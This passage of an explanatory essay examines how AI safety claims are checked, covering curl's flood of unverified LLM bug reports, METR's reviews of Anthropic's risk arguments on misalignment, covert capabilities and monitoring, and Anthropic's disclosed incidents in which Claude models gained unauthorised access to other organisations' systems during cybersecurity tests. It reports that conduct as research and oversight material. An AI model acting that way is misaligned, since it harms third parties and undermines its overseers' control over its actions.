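Proposed changes to curl's code haven't caused the same trouble. About 200 automatic jobs test each change, and nobody needs to spend time on it until it passes. A report that the code is unsafe has no such filter. Requiring reporters to include a program that triggers the flaw would help filter these reports, but some honest reporters can't write one, and the program can itself be wrong, as the wolfSSL case showed. Language models do find real vulnerabilities, such as the one in lcms2, but the number of claims that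 nobody had checked before sending overwhelmed curl.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk argument

Outside critics can also examine a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects it throughout its work. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models either lacking dangerous abilities or not being misaligned.

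METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, the methods had not put the claim of low risk to a severe test. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

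It matters which part of the argument holds up, because models' capabilities are growing quickly. With some invented figures, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is

$$0.20\times0.01\times0.50=0.1\%.$$

If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. Someone who accepted the first estimate because of the earlier model's limits would have no reason to accept it for the later model.

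Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but couldn't test the models to see whether the gaps mattered.

METR had already reached a similar verdict on another argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim in an earlier report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about using the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. METR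 updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

METR reviewed the research section of the August report with access to a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, this time for models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations of future models, not observations of current ones.

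Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR staff access similar to that of employees, but that this access is at the company's discretion. It contrasts this with the strict independence rules for bank examiners. METR's willingness to reject the reasoning in Anthropic's reports is some evidence against the worry, though readers can't tell what METR would have written if it had a guaranteed right of access.

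### Missed flaws and unpublished failures

Even a developer with full access to its own records can miss a serious incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to help search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

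Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than it might seem from the number of transcripts. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to find.

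Published cases rarely include this much detail about the search. DeGrave and colleagues showed that attributions can lead researchers to a real shortcut, but one case can't show how often they do. Suppose 50 teams inspect heatmaps from flawed classifiers, and five notice the flaw and publish it. The other 45 have nothing striking to report, so a reader of the literature would find five successes and no failures, although the detection rate was 10%.

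Companies have a further reason to publicise successes. Trębacz and colleagues mention critical failures that OpenAI's reviewer prevented, but don't count the serious bugs it missed. Stenberg could give the precision of the reports sent to curl because its developers had judged both the good and the bad ones, but even they can't count the vulnerabilities that nobody reported.

A company's control over publication could make this bias worse. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that the review existed. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.
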